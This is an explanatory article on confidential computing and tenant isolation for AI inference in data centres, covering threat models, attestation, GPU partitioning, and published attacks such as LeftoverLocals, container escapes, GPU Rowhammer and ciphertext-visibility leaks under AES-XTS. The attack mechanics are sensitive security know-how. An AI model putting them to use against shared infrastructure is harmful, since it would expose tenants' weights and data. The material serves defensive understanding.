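# Confidential computing and the separation of compute spaces in AI data centres

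## What is being protected, and from whom

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data and code hidden from the rest of a computer while the computer works on them. AI data centres use it alongside an older defence, compute-space separation, which gives each workload processors, memory and network paths that other workloads cannot address. Separation protects customers from one another but does little to protect them from the company that runs the data centre, because that company's software and staff do the separating. Confidential computing exists largely to protect customers' data and code from that company.

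Suppose an insurer wants a language model to summarise medical claims. It licenses a proprietary model from an AI developer and rents a server with eight GPUs from a cloud company. The developer owns the model and the insurer owns the data. The insurer is also a tenant, meaning a customer or team whose workload runs on machines shared with others. The cloud company is the operator, which runs the data centre and controls the host software and hardware. The GPU maker NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for a very similar arrangement, in which a developer delivers encrypted weights into an environment that the customer controls. The customer never holds readable weights, and the developer sees none of the customer's data unless the customer allows it. In *Confidential Computing for AI*, NVIDIA argues that regulated companies otherwise have to choose between running an open model themselves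 and sending private data to a model in somebody else's cloud. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the hardware, but companies holding medical records do face that choice.

### The path of a prompt and a set of weights

Before anyone types a prompt, the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model) are files in the cloud company's storage, which security engineers call data at rest. If the files are unencrypted, storage administrators can read them, and so can an intruder who reaches the disks. Encryption helps only if those people can't get the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes the risks of keeping the key in the cloud company's own key-management service. The cloud company can technically use the key, and an intruder who takes over the model owner's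 administrator account can gain decryption rights with one edit to the access policy.

The prompt arrives over the network as data in transit. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts ordinary secure web traffic, hides it from anyone tapping the line, but only up to the machine where the encrypted connection ends. If that machine is the operator's gateway, the operator can read the prompt there. The Canadian AI company Cohere describes a way to prevent this for its hosted models in its *Security Model*. The customer's software encrypts each request with keys that originate inside the protected machine, so the load balancer carries only ciphertext.

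Both kinds of encryption stop protecting the weights and the prompt in the CPU's memory, where a program has to decrypt them to use them. From then on they are data in use. Kerner (2026) writes in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the protection disappears the moment a model processes a prompt. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting them, would remove the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

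On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into virtual machines, has the most power to read this memory. Whoever controls the hypervisor controls every virtual machine running on it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), describes the cloud provider's access to customers' memory as unrestricted.

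Confidential computing protects data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment", according to the industry's standard definition in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The Consortium requires some assurance that outsiders cannot read the data inside, change the data, or change the code. The usual form today is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine whose memory is encrypted and inaccessible to the hypervisor. According to ANSSI, the processor reads data from memory, decrypts them with a key specific to the running workload, computes on them in isolation, and encrypts the results as they leave for memory.

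An attacker who cannot read memory may still be able to tamper with it. Integrity means that the processor detects altered memory, and freshness means that memory returns the latest value written. Manufacturers differ on how much of either they promise, and the Confidential Computing Consortium calls this a grey area.

The data travel from CPU memory to the GPU over a link called PCIe. In *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper for NVIDIA, Nertney (2023) points out that PCIe bus analysers are common test equipment. An analyser fitted between the host and the GPU records everything that passes between them. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a processor and a memory module and watches or alters their traffic. So on an ordinary machine, anyone with this equipment and a few undisturbed minutes at the server could read the data, as could the host software.

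The weights end up in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU. They must be in plaintext there because the GPU cannot compute on ciphertext. On an ordinary host, administrators can freely read and modify both the GPU's control registers and its memory over PCIe, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). Most data-centre servers also have a management controller, a small second computer with its own network connection that technicians use to repair machines remotely. Nertney describes it as having full access to everything in the server. GPU confidential computing is the GPU mode that blocks host access, encrypts traffic to and from the GPU, and keeps the management controller off any path to tenant data.

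The insurer rents the whole server, so the operator can use GPU passthrough, which assigns each physical GPU to a single virtual machine. A smaller customer might get only part of a GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a GPU into hardware partitions for different users. Strangers would then be using the other partitions.

A large model would not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA has measured its confidential mode on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B-FP8, whose 397 billion parameters take up nearly 400 gigabytes at about one byte each. The H100 GPUs that Gu and colleagues tested hold 80 gigabytes each, so the weights alone would nearly fill five of them. The model therefore has to be split across several GPUs, which pass intermediate results to one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. Those results derive from the prompt and the weights, and on an ordinary machine someone who tapped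 the link could read them. The links between GPUs have been studied less than the rest of the path. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their design, and Gu and colleagues had to test a single GPU because their eight-GPU host did not support the confidential mode across several.

The answer then travels back through GPU memory, PCIe, CPU memory and the network, past the same possible readers. The serving software is another possible reader, because it may write prompts and answers to a log. Many providers promise "zero data retention", but this is a policy that customers cannot check. According to Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, the security company Dragos reported evidence in November 2026 of privacy failures at several inference providers, some of them on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which routes requests to such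 providers, then withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of their endpoints.

A customer who wants more than a promise relies on attestation, a signed report of what hardware and software is running that can be traced to the chip maker. Whoever checks the report before sending data or keys is the relying party. In the example, the AI developer is a relying party because it must decide whether to release the key to its weights, and the insurer is another. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), the Confidential Computing Consortium's guide to adopting the technology, does not count an encrypted virtual machine as confidential computing unless it is attested. Without attestation, the hardware may still be protecting the data, but nothing prevents data from being sent to a machine whose protection has failed.

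Attestation also shows which components a customer must still trust. These form the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor from this base, but many components can remain. For its hosted service, Cohere lists the CPU and its firmware, the GPU and its firmware, Intel's attestation service, the pipeline that builds the software, the software itself and the customer's own computer. Some of the low-level firmware is closed source, so a customer can confirm its version but cannot inspect it.

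These protections arrived in stages. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), from about 2015, protected part of a single program. Developers had to split their applications in two, and ANSSI lists slow handling of large memory and the lack of GPU support among the reasons they looked for alternatives. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypted the memory of whole virtual machines, followed in 2016, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Intel helped found the Confidential Computing Consortium in 2019. AMD's later SEV-SNP, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) made the confidential virtual machine the common form, since existing applications run in it unchanged. Academic designs for GPUs appeared from 2018, but the first commercial version came with NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which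 reached early access in July 2023. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin architecture as the third generation of the technology. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA added a version for dedicated servers at outside cloud companies, as Sina reported in *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

### Who distrusts whom

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way conflict. The developer fears that the operator's administrators will copy the weights. The insurer fears that the operator will look at its claims while the model processes them, and that the developer will misuse or leak them. The operator fears that a tenant's workload may contain malicious code that tries to break out and take over the host. Outside this three-way conflict, tenants also distrust each other, because they share buildings, networks and sometimes chips with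 companies they know nothing about, possibly competitors.

The developer also has to guard against the insurer. On an ordinary rented server, the insurer's engineers have administrator rights inside the virtual machine and could copy the weights as easily as the cloud company could. Protecting a licensed model therefore means locking the people who rent the machine out of it. The strictest of the Confidential Computing Consortium's three levels of adoption does this by disabling remote logins and interactive shells, so that only the approved workload and a few supporting tools can run.

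In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the same reference architecture, the model provider controls the contents of the approved workload, the software image that runs inside the protected machine. NVIDIA trusts the provider to define that image but not to access the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs. But the image handles every prompt in plaintext, and NVIDIA states that the design offers no protection if the provider supplies a malicious image. Confidential computing can remove the insurer's need to trust the operator, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the insurer must still trust the developer unless it can audit the program. They propose opening the source code to all parties and having each of them rebuild the program and compare the results.

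### The adversaries

ANSSI sorts attackers into tenants, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and manufacturers together with their supply chains. The table lists the hypervisor separately from its administrators, because an outside intruder can take over the hypervisor without help from staff. It also adds hostile code inside the protected workload. It shows what each defence is meant to protect against, not how well it works.

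| Adversary | Reach on an ordinary server | What separation is meant to stop | What confidential computing is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Its own virtual machine, and more if it breaks out or picks up leaks from shared hardware | Addressing anyone else's memory, GPU or network | Reading a neighbour's memory even after breaking out to the host |
| Compromised hypervisor | The memory of every virtual machine on the server, the GPUs, all input and output | Spread to other servers; nothing on its own server, where it does the separating | Reading or altering protected memory and the traffic to the GPU |
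| Dishonest administrator | All of the above, plus disks, settings and the management controller | Access to machines outside the administrator's duties | Reading weights, prompts or keys with administrative tools |
| Someone with physical access | Memory modules, buses, ports, disks | Little, apart from dedicated hardware in a locked room | Simple attacks, on some vendors' terms; invasive ones on nobody's |
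| Chip maker | The keys and firmware underneath every other protection | Nothing | Nothing, since its products are in the trusted computing base |
| Malicious code inside the workload | Everything the workload itself can read | Entry to other tenants' space, and outbound connections that network rules forbid | Unapproved code receiving keys; nothing once a relying party has approved the code |

The two defences overlap most in the first row. ANSSI considers that ordinary virtual machines should give adequate protection against another tenant, and recommends confidential ones as a second layer. The defences do not overlap against the administrator, where ANSSI describes confidential computing as the only hardware-based protection on the market. Protection from the administrator is also what vendors are mainly selling. However, ANSSI does not think the technology is secure enough against a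 hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Cohere, by contrast, tells customers that neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can read their prompts. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an attack. Cohere lists side channels and deep physical access separately as residual risks, while ANSSI is asking whether a customer should depend on the technology when the provider may be hostile.

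In the case described in the last row, confidential computing can even make the operator less safe, because a host that cannot read a tenant's memory cannot scan it for malicious code. The operator must then rely on separation and on what it can observe from outside.

### What the vendors exclude

No vendor claims that confidential computing protects availability. The operator can still switch the server off, cut its network or refuse to start the workload. Bertani et al., in *Confidential Computing*, compare the stated threat models of Intel TDX, AMD SEV, Arm CCA and IBM's Protected Execution Facility, and find denial of service against the guest out of scope in all four. The protection can also make an outage harder to recover from. Nertney notes that the keys for the virtual machine and the GPU are lost when either shuts down, so the insurer loses anything it has not saved elsewhere.

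The vendors agree only about the most extreme physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope, but includes "basic" ones, such as monitoring a bus or plugging a device into a port. Nertney's 2023 paper takes the same approach, with the goal that interposers on PCIe and memory buses should leak nothing. NVIDIA's reference architecture, however, excludes physical attacks without distinguishing simple from advanced ones. The CPU makers also differ. According to Bertani et al., Intel covers the extraction of data from chilled memory modules, AMD and IBM do not, and Arm leaves it to whoever builds the chip. The documents therefore differ on whether the guarantee covers a technician with a bus analyser, which is one reason for buyers to read the exclusions for their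 exact CPU and GPU.

The exclusions above contradict the claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats this claim from the digital-asset custodian Vaultody.

Side channels are another general exclusion. A side channel leaks information through timing, contention or traffic size, without anyone reading the data. If two programs that are meant to be separated use one deliberately to communicate, it is called a covert channel. Bertani et al. mark side channels in the processor's architecture as out of scope for all four CPU technologies. The Confidential Computing Consortium divides responsibility for defending against side channels among chip vendors, other suppliers and the people who write the application, which in practice gives the insurer and the developer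 work they may not have expected. Cohere warns that even when every payload is encrypted, an observer can see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they call.

Attacks on the processor's supply chain are also out of scope, including tampering during manufacture and theft of the keys that the maker puts into each chip. ANSSI also excludes attackers powerful enough to coerce a supplier, which in practice means states. Faults in the protected workload are out of scope as well and remain the customer's responsibility, because a TEE runs a program whether or not it is vulnerable.

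The Consortium claims less for confidential computing than much of the marketing does. Its stated aim is that the operator should no longer find it "economically or logically viable" to get at the data, and it adds that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently. This is a serious qualification for very valuable model weights, because a more valuable target justifies more expensive attacks.

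Because the guarantee partly or wholly excludes physical attacks, it depends on the data centre's physical security. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation report does not show who operates the machine. The insurer can confirm that a genuine chip is running the approved software, but cannot tell from the report whether the chip is in the cloud company's guarded hall or in a room where someone could tamper with it undisturbed. ANSSI advises customers who fear targeted attacks by the provider itself to move to a provider they trust or run their own hardware in a facility they secure themselves.

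## Choosing how far to separate tenants

An operator with several tenants has to decide how much of a machine any two of them may share. Sharing keeps expensive GPUs busy, but a tenant might use any shared part to reach another's data. The operator has to divide both the host computer (its CPUs, memory and operating system) and the GPUs, because a strong division of the GPUs does little good if tenants can still reach each other through the host.

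### From a shared driver to a separate server

Containers are the lightest way to divide the host. A container packages a program with its own files and its own view of the system. But all the containers on a host share an operating-system kernel and a GPU driver, so a flaw in either exposes every tenant. Many operators use Kubernetes, a scheduling program, to place containers and sort tenants into "namespaces". Introl (2025) warns in *Multi-tenant GPU security* that namespaces alone are not enough when tenants share GPUs. Containers suit teams within one company.

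A small job leaves most of a GPU idle. With time-slicing, several tenants take turns on the same GPU. An administrator lists one GPU as several "replicas", and Kubernetes assigns them as if they were separate devices. According to Introl, this gives the tenants neither memory isolation nor fault isolation, and one tenant's crash can stop everyone's work. The GPU's page tables, which translate each program's addresses into physical locations, do keep well-behaved programs out of each other's data, but all the tenants' data is stored in the same memory chips. Time-slicing wastes the least capacity and suits development and testing among people who trust one another.

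Since the Ampere generation, MIG has let operators split one GPU's hardware into as many as seven partitions. Each has its own processors, banks of the large on-chip cache, memory controllers and address lines to memory, so a tenant who overloads or crashes one partition should not disturb the others. The partitions still share the chip's power supply, its PCIe link and some control circuits. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that partitions on NVIDIA's GH200 also share a set of memory-access counters, through which tenants can leak information to each other. NVIDIA told them it does not consider this a security issue.

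The host also matters on the GH200, because NVIDIA's virtual GPU software does not support the chip's Arm CPU. Operators therefore give the GH200's MIG partitions to containers, so tenants have separate GPU processors but share a driver.

MIG wastes some capacity because the partitions come in fixed sizes. On an 80-gigabyte H100, NVIDIA divides the memory into eight slices and the processors into seven. Two 40-gigabyte partitions use all the memory but only six of the seven processor slices. MIG also cannot help a tenant whose model is too big for one GPU. Introl considers MIG suitable for most companies with several tenants. That seems right for departments of one company, but a hospital sharing a chip with unrelated organisations has reason to want stronger separation.

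A virtual GPU gives part of a GPU to a virtual machine. Each tenant then has its own kernel and its own copy of the driver, and a tenant trying to break out has to get through the hypervisor or NVIDIA's software on the host. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that limits which parts of the server's memory a device can reach, keeps the GPU out of memory that the tenant does not own. A virtual GPU may use either a MIG partition or a time-slice with a fixed share of memory, and the MIG partition separates tenants more strongly. Operators also choose virtual GPUs because they can move a running virtual machine to another server.

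With GPU passthrough, tenants no longer share a GPU. They still share the hypervisor, the CPU's caches, the memory modules, the server's power supply and the switches that carry PCIe and NVLink traffic. On an eight-GPU server, the operator must set the NVLink switches to connect only GPUs that belong to the same tenant. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Passthrough suits unrelated tenants with sensitive data, but any GPU capacity a tenant does not use sits idle.

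The strongest ordinary option is to give each tenant a whole server, so that tenants share only the network, the storage and the building. The operator may keep a hypervisor on the machine or rent it out as "bare metal", without one. A bare-metal tenant has much more control over the hardware, which creates a risk for the next tenant. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM, changed one bit in the firmware of the server's management controller and gave the server back. When Eclypsium rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the controllers' factory firmware between customers.

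Management controllers therefore need separating too. The operator should put them on their own network, which no tenant can reach, and block the path from a tenant's operating system to the controller inside the server. Otherwise a tenant who takes over one controller could try the same attack on every other controller in the hall.

Tenants' ordinary traffic also needs to be separated, since servers exchange data over networks even when they share no hardware. Virtual networks separate it on Ethernet, and partition keys do so on InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters. Switches, or network cards that the tenant cannot reprogram, should enforce this separation, because a bare-metal tenant can change any rule in its own operating system. To protect very valuable model weights, some operators also disconnect the whole cluster from outside networks.

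| Option | What the operator divides | What tenants still share | Capacity left unused | Suitable tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers with one GPU driver | Files and processes | Kernel, driver, CPU caches, links, power | Little, if teams can swap GPUs | Teams in one company |
| Time-slicing | Turns on the GPU | The GPU's memory, caches and counters, and usually the driver | Least of all | Developers and testers who trust each other |
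| MIG partitions | GPU processors, cache banks, memory controllers | GPU power, PCIe link, some counters; the driver too if tenants use containers | Remainders of fixed sizes | Departments and customers with small models and less sensitive data |
| Virtual GPUs | Kernel and driver, plus a share of the GPU | Hypervisor, NVIDIA's host software, the physical GPU | Memory shares that tenants do not fill | Tenants who need a virtual machine and part of a GPU |
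| GPU passthrough | Whole GPUs | Hypervisor, CPU caches, memory modules, PCIe and NVLink switches, server power | The rest of each GPU | Strangers with sensitive data |
| Whole server | Everything inside the server | Network, storage, building | The rest of the server | Tenants with large models, regulated data or valuable weights |
| Separate tenant networks (added to any option) | Traffic between servers | Cables and switches, unless the operator buys a second set | Almost none for virtual networks | All tenants |
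| Separate management network (added to any option) | Access to management controllers | The operator's repair staff and tools | A few extra switches | All tenants |

### Four tenants on one server

Suppose an operator has one server with eight H100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A bank needs 200 gigabytes for its model and working data, a law firm needs 120, a clinic needs 30 and a start-up testing a small model needs 8.

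With whole-GPU assignment, the bank gets four GPUs, because serving software splits models most easily over two, four or eight. The law firm gets two, and the clinic and the start-up get one each. The server is full, but the tenants use only 358 of its 640 gigabytes, or 56 per cent.

Partitions don't help the bank or the law firm, whose models need several whole GPUs. But the clinic and the start-up would fit together on a single GPU. The clinic could take a partition of 40 gigabytes with three-sevenths of the processors, and the start-up one of 10 gigabytes with one-seventh. This would free a second GPU and leave room on the shared one for three more partitions of 10 gigabytes. Keeping these two tenants on separate chips therefore reduces the operator's usable capacity by at least one GPU in eight.

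Partitioning would also prevent the clinic from using all of a GPU's processors at busy times, and the clinic would share a chip with a company it knows nothing about. An operator that takes medical confidentiality seriously should give the clinic its own GPU and charge for it. If both tenants were departments of the same hospital, partitions would be the better choice, preferably in separate virtual machines so that the two do not share a driver.

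Giving each of the four tenants its own eight-GPU server would use 32 GPUs for work that eight could do. Only the bank might find that worth paying for.

### Data left in GPU memory

Separation can fail if a GPU does not clear its memory between tenants. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published *LeftoverLocals*. GPUs have a small, fast "local memory" close to their processors, and some GPUs did not clear it between programs, so the second program could read what the first had left behind. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, Sorensen and Khlaaf recovered about 181 megabytes for each question put to a language model with seven billion parameters, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

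The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find it in NVIDIA's. Apple fixed it in its newer chips, and Qualcomm issued a firmware patch for some devices. AMD offered a mode that clears local memory and stops programs from running side by side, but administrators had to switch it on, so operators with older AMD cards should check that setting. Introl recommends overwriting all GPU memory with zeros between sessions on shared hardware, and says this has little effect on speed.

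### Escapes from GPU containers

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs. It runs with the host's highest privileges each time a container starts, so a mistake in it can give a tenant control of the host. NVIDIA has fixed such mistakes more than once. In September 2024 it released version 1.16.2 to fix a flaw that could let a malicious container access the host's files.

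In 2025 NVIDIA disclosed another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, that could give a container root access (full administrative control) to the host. The toolkit ran with the host's privileges but accepted a setting from the tenant's container image. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that the flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7 and that NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. NVIDIA also fixed GPU Operator, its software for managing GPUs under Kubernetes, in version 25.3.1. Operators who had not updated since the 2024 fix were vulnerable to the new flaw.

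These flaws were in software, so they did not depend on the GPU model. MIG would not have helped, because an attacker who controls the host can read the data of every container there, whichever partition each one uses. Updating the software fixes the known flaws. To guard against unknown ones, an operator can run each tenant's containers inside that tenant's own virtual machine, so that an attacker who escapes from a container reaches only a system that the tenant already controls.

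### Bits flipped in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks let a program change data in memory that it has no permission to access. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed tightly into rows. When a program activates one row again and again, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits change. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced this effect on an NVIDIA GPU, about a decade after researchers learned of it in CPU memory.

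GPUHammer flipped eight bits across four sections of memory in an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory. Flipping the most significant bit of a neural network weight's exponent makes the weight far larger or smaller, and a single flip cut accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent across five image-recognition models. In one demonstration on the project page, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The attack required the attacker and the victim to have data in the same section of memory, which can happen under time-slicing.

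Lin and colleagues ran their attack with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores a few extra bits with each block of data so the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. In July 2025 NVIDIA urged customers to enable it, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. On the A6000, ECC slows AI models by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of the memory.

The attacks became more serious in 2026. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that two teams used bit flips in GPU memory to take control of the whole host when its IOMMU was off. The Toronto researchers behind GPUHammer did so with the IOMMU on. ECC still stopped all of these attacks.

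In August 2026 the Toronto group disclosed an attack that ECC does not stop. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to activate the row next to the target far more often than earlier attacks did. With ECC off, the attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Taking over the host required about a minute on each card. There were so many flips that two or three sometimes landed in the same 16-byte block, which is more than ECC can repair.

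With ECC on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 double bit flips on the A6000 that the hardware detected but could not correct. ECC also mistook one triple flip for a single error and changed the wrong bit. An attacker could exploit even the detected errors, because the corrupted data stayed usable for the roughly ten milliseconds the driver took to stop the program. An ordinary program could corrupt the GPU's page tables to reach memory that did not belong to it, and then take over the host. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes.

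Turning on the IOMMU blocked attacks that used the 26 usable double flips, but the triple flip still led to a takeover. Disrupting other tenants is easier, because each uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program until someone resets the GPU. Lin and colleagues could cause about one such error an hour.

The GPUThor researchers tested ECC on only one of four cards, the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that had ECC switched off and gave customers no way to switch it on, so a tenant there could not have followed NVIDIA's 2025 advice to enable it. *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, an article by The Next Web, wrongly states that the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards.

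According to the research-computing consortium OSG (2026), NVIDIA now advises customers to enable both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how tenants share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. The Hacker News reported in *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) that the researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between tenants at all. Passthrough should also limit the attack, because the driver under attack then belongs to the attacker's own virtual machine.

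Large AI models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, and nobody has yet shown a Rowhammer attack on such a GPU. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips in the one HBM card they tested, an A30, or in the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reported none on cards with HBM2e, a later version of HBM.

This is reassuring but does not prove that HBM is safe. Lin and colleagues did not test the H100 or anything newer. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips flipped bits after about 20,000 activations, not far above the 12,300 to 15,800 that the GDDR6 cards needed. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would also defeat the ECC on an A100, an older data-centre GPU with HBM, but they have not produced one on that GPU.

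Data-centre GPUs limit the damage from crashes. NVIDIA says that an uncorrectable error on the A100 or H100 stops only the application that encounters it, while other tenants' work continues. Some Hopper and Blackwell cards also have error correction inside the memory chips, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says it is always on.

### Why separation does not keep out the operator

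The operator can change all of these boundaries, because its staff choose the MIG partitions, configure the IOMMU, group the GPUs on the NVLink switches and write the network rules. GPU passthrough leaves the operator's hypervisor in place. Renting a bare-metal server removes the hypervisor, but the operator still controls the management controller and has physical access to the server.

Tenants also have trouble checking what the operator has done. A tenant can often see whether ECC is on, but it can't see the switch settings or who can log in to the management controller. Even an honest operator may get one of these settings wrong without any tenant noticing.

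## Encrypting memory, and what the encryption leaves out

A tenant that distrusts the operator needs protection that the operator's software cannot reconfigure. The processor provides this for a confidential virtual machine by encrypting the machine's memory and restricting what other software can do with it. On current servers, the access restrictions provide at least as much of the protection as the encryption does.

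### From the processor to the memory chips

Suppose the insurer's virtual machine changes one value in a medical claim. The processor first stores the new value in its cache, in plaintext. Processors exchange data with memory in 64-byte cache lines, and the line holding the value eventually moves from the cache to the memory controller, the circuit that handles traffic to the memory modules.

*Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes the next steps. The top bits of the line's address carry a key number. The controller looks up this number in an internal table that software cannot read to find the virtual machine's key. It then divides the line into four blocks of 16 bytes, encrypts each with the standard cipher AES, and sends the ciphertext to the memory module. When the processor needs the line again, the controller retrieves the ciphertext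 and decrypts it.

On Intel processors, a hypervisor can ordinarily assign any key number to any page of memory. TDX reserves some numbers for confidential virtual machines, and the processor accepts them only in a special mode that the hypervisor cannot use. AMD's processors use an on-chip random number generator to create keys for each new virtual machine. On both makes, a virtual machine keeps some pages outside this protection so that it can exchange data with disks and network cards.

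### The AES-XTS formula

Intel encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a mode of using AES that engineers designed for disks. In the notation of Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, slightly simplified, the formula is:

C = E(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E(K₂, N) · αʲ

- P is a 16-byte block of plaintext, and C is the resulting ciphertext.
- E(K, X) means "encrypt X with AES under the key K".
- K₁ is the key for the data, and K₂ is a separate key for the location.
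- ⊕ is exclusive or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.
- N identifies the location. On a disk it is the sector number, and in memory it comes from the physical address.
- j is the block's position within that location, counting from 0.
- α is a fixed element of a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. Multiplying by α shifts all the bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, flips four fixed bits. αʲ means doing this j times.
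- T is the "tweak", a value that depends only on the location and K₂.

The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. AMD uses the closely related XOR-Encrypt-XOR construction. Its tweak is based on the physical address and, since the second-generation EPYC processors, also on a random value generated at each boot.

The formula includes no timestamp or write counter, so until the keys change, the same plaintext at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. This matters little if a thief steals a switched-off laptop, because the thief sees only one version of each block. NIST, the US standards institute, approves the mode for keeping data on storage devices confidential (*XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices*, 2026). Memory in a running server is harder to protect, because an observer may see the ciphertext at the same address thousands of times.

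### A field with two values

As a toy example of the problem, suppose a cipher uses four-bit blocks. A program records a claim as either refused (0000) or approved (0001), and might store this decision at address A or address B.

| Address | Tweak T | Plaintext P | P ⊕ T | After the cipher | Ciphertext C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0110 | 0000 (refused) | 0110 | 1101 | 1011 |
| A | 0110 | 0001 (approved) | 0111 | 0101 | 0011 |
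| B | 1001 | 0000 (refused) | 1001 | 0111 | 1110 |
| B | 1001 | 0001 (approved) | 1000 | 1100 | 0101 |

An observer who compares A with B learns nothing. But if the program uses address A for one claim after another, and the observer sees 1011, 0011, 0011, 1011, then the first and last claims had the same outcome and the middle two had the other. If the observer knows the outcome of any one claim, perhaps because it was their own, they can work out all four without the key.

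Real blocks have 128 bits, so the attack works only if the rest of the block stays the same or takes few values. This is more common than one might expect. *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Effects of Ciphertext Visibility under AMD SEV* (AMD, 2022) gives the example of an eight-byte secret that straddles two blocks. If its first byte shares a block with fifteen bytes that never change, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts.

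Cryptographic keys are at risk too. Some signing programs go through a secret key bit by bit and swap two stored numbers whenever the bit is 1. Programmers make both cases take the same time so that an attacker can't learn the bit from the timing. But the ciphertext changes only when the numbers swap, so an attacker who can see it can recover the key one bit at a time. AMD recommends writing the result to a new address each time, or storing a counter beside the secret so that the block changes with every write. Intel points out that adding a random value only once does not help, because the same data still encrypt to the same ciphertext on every write.

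These remedies use extra memory, and application developers must apply them. Model weights are probably less exposed than keys, because a server loads the weights once and rarely rewrites them, and a 16-byte block of weights has a vast number of possible values. But an attacker who obtains the key that decrypts the weights does not need to read them from memory.

### Altered data and old data

Encryption also does not stop someone from writing to memory. If an attacker changes a block of AES-XTS ciphertext, the controller decrypts it to 16 bytes of nonsense and passes them to the program without a warning.

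An attacker can also write an old ciphertext back to memory. This is called a replay attack, and it too works without the key. Suppose the insurer dismisses an employee, and its software changes that person's access flag from 1 to 0. An attacker who saved the earlier ciphertext can put it back at the same address, where it decrypts correctly to 1.

To provide integrity, the processor can store a message authentication code (MAC) with each line. A MAC is a short value that the processor computes from the data with a secret key. If someone changes the data, the MAC no longer matches. But a MAC alone does not provide freshness, because an attacker can save old data and its MAC, then restore both later. To detect this, the processor also has to keep a record of the latest version somewhere the attacker cannot roll back.

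### The counter tree in the first SGX chips

Intel's original SGX, for laptops and desktop computers, protected confidentiality, integrity and freshness even against someone who could read and rewrite the memory chips. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, explains the design. Each cache line had a 56-bit version counter that changed with every write, and the encryption formula included it:

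C = P ⊕ E(K, address ‖ block number ‖ version)

The symbol ‖ means joining strings end to end. Because every write used a new version, writing the same value twice gave two unrelated ciphertexts, so the attack on the refused and approved claims would have failed.

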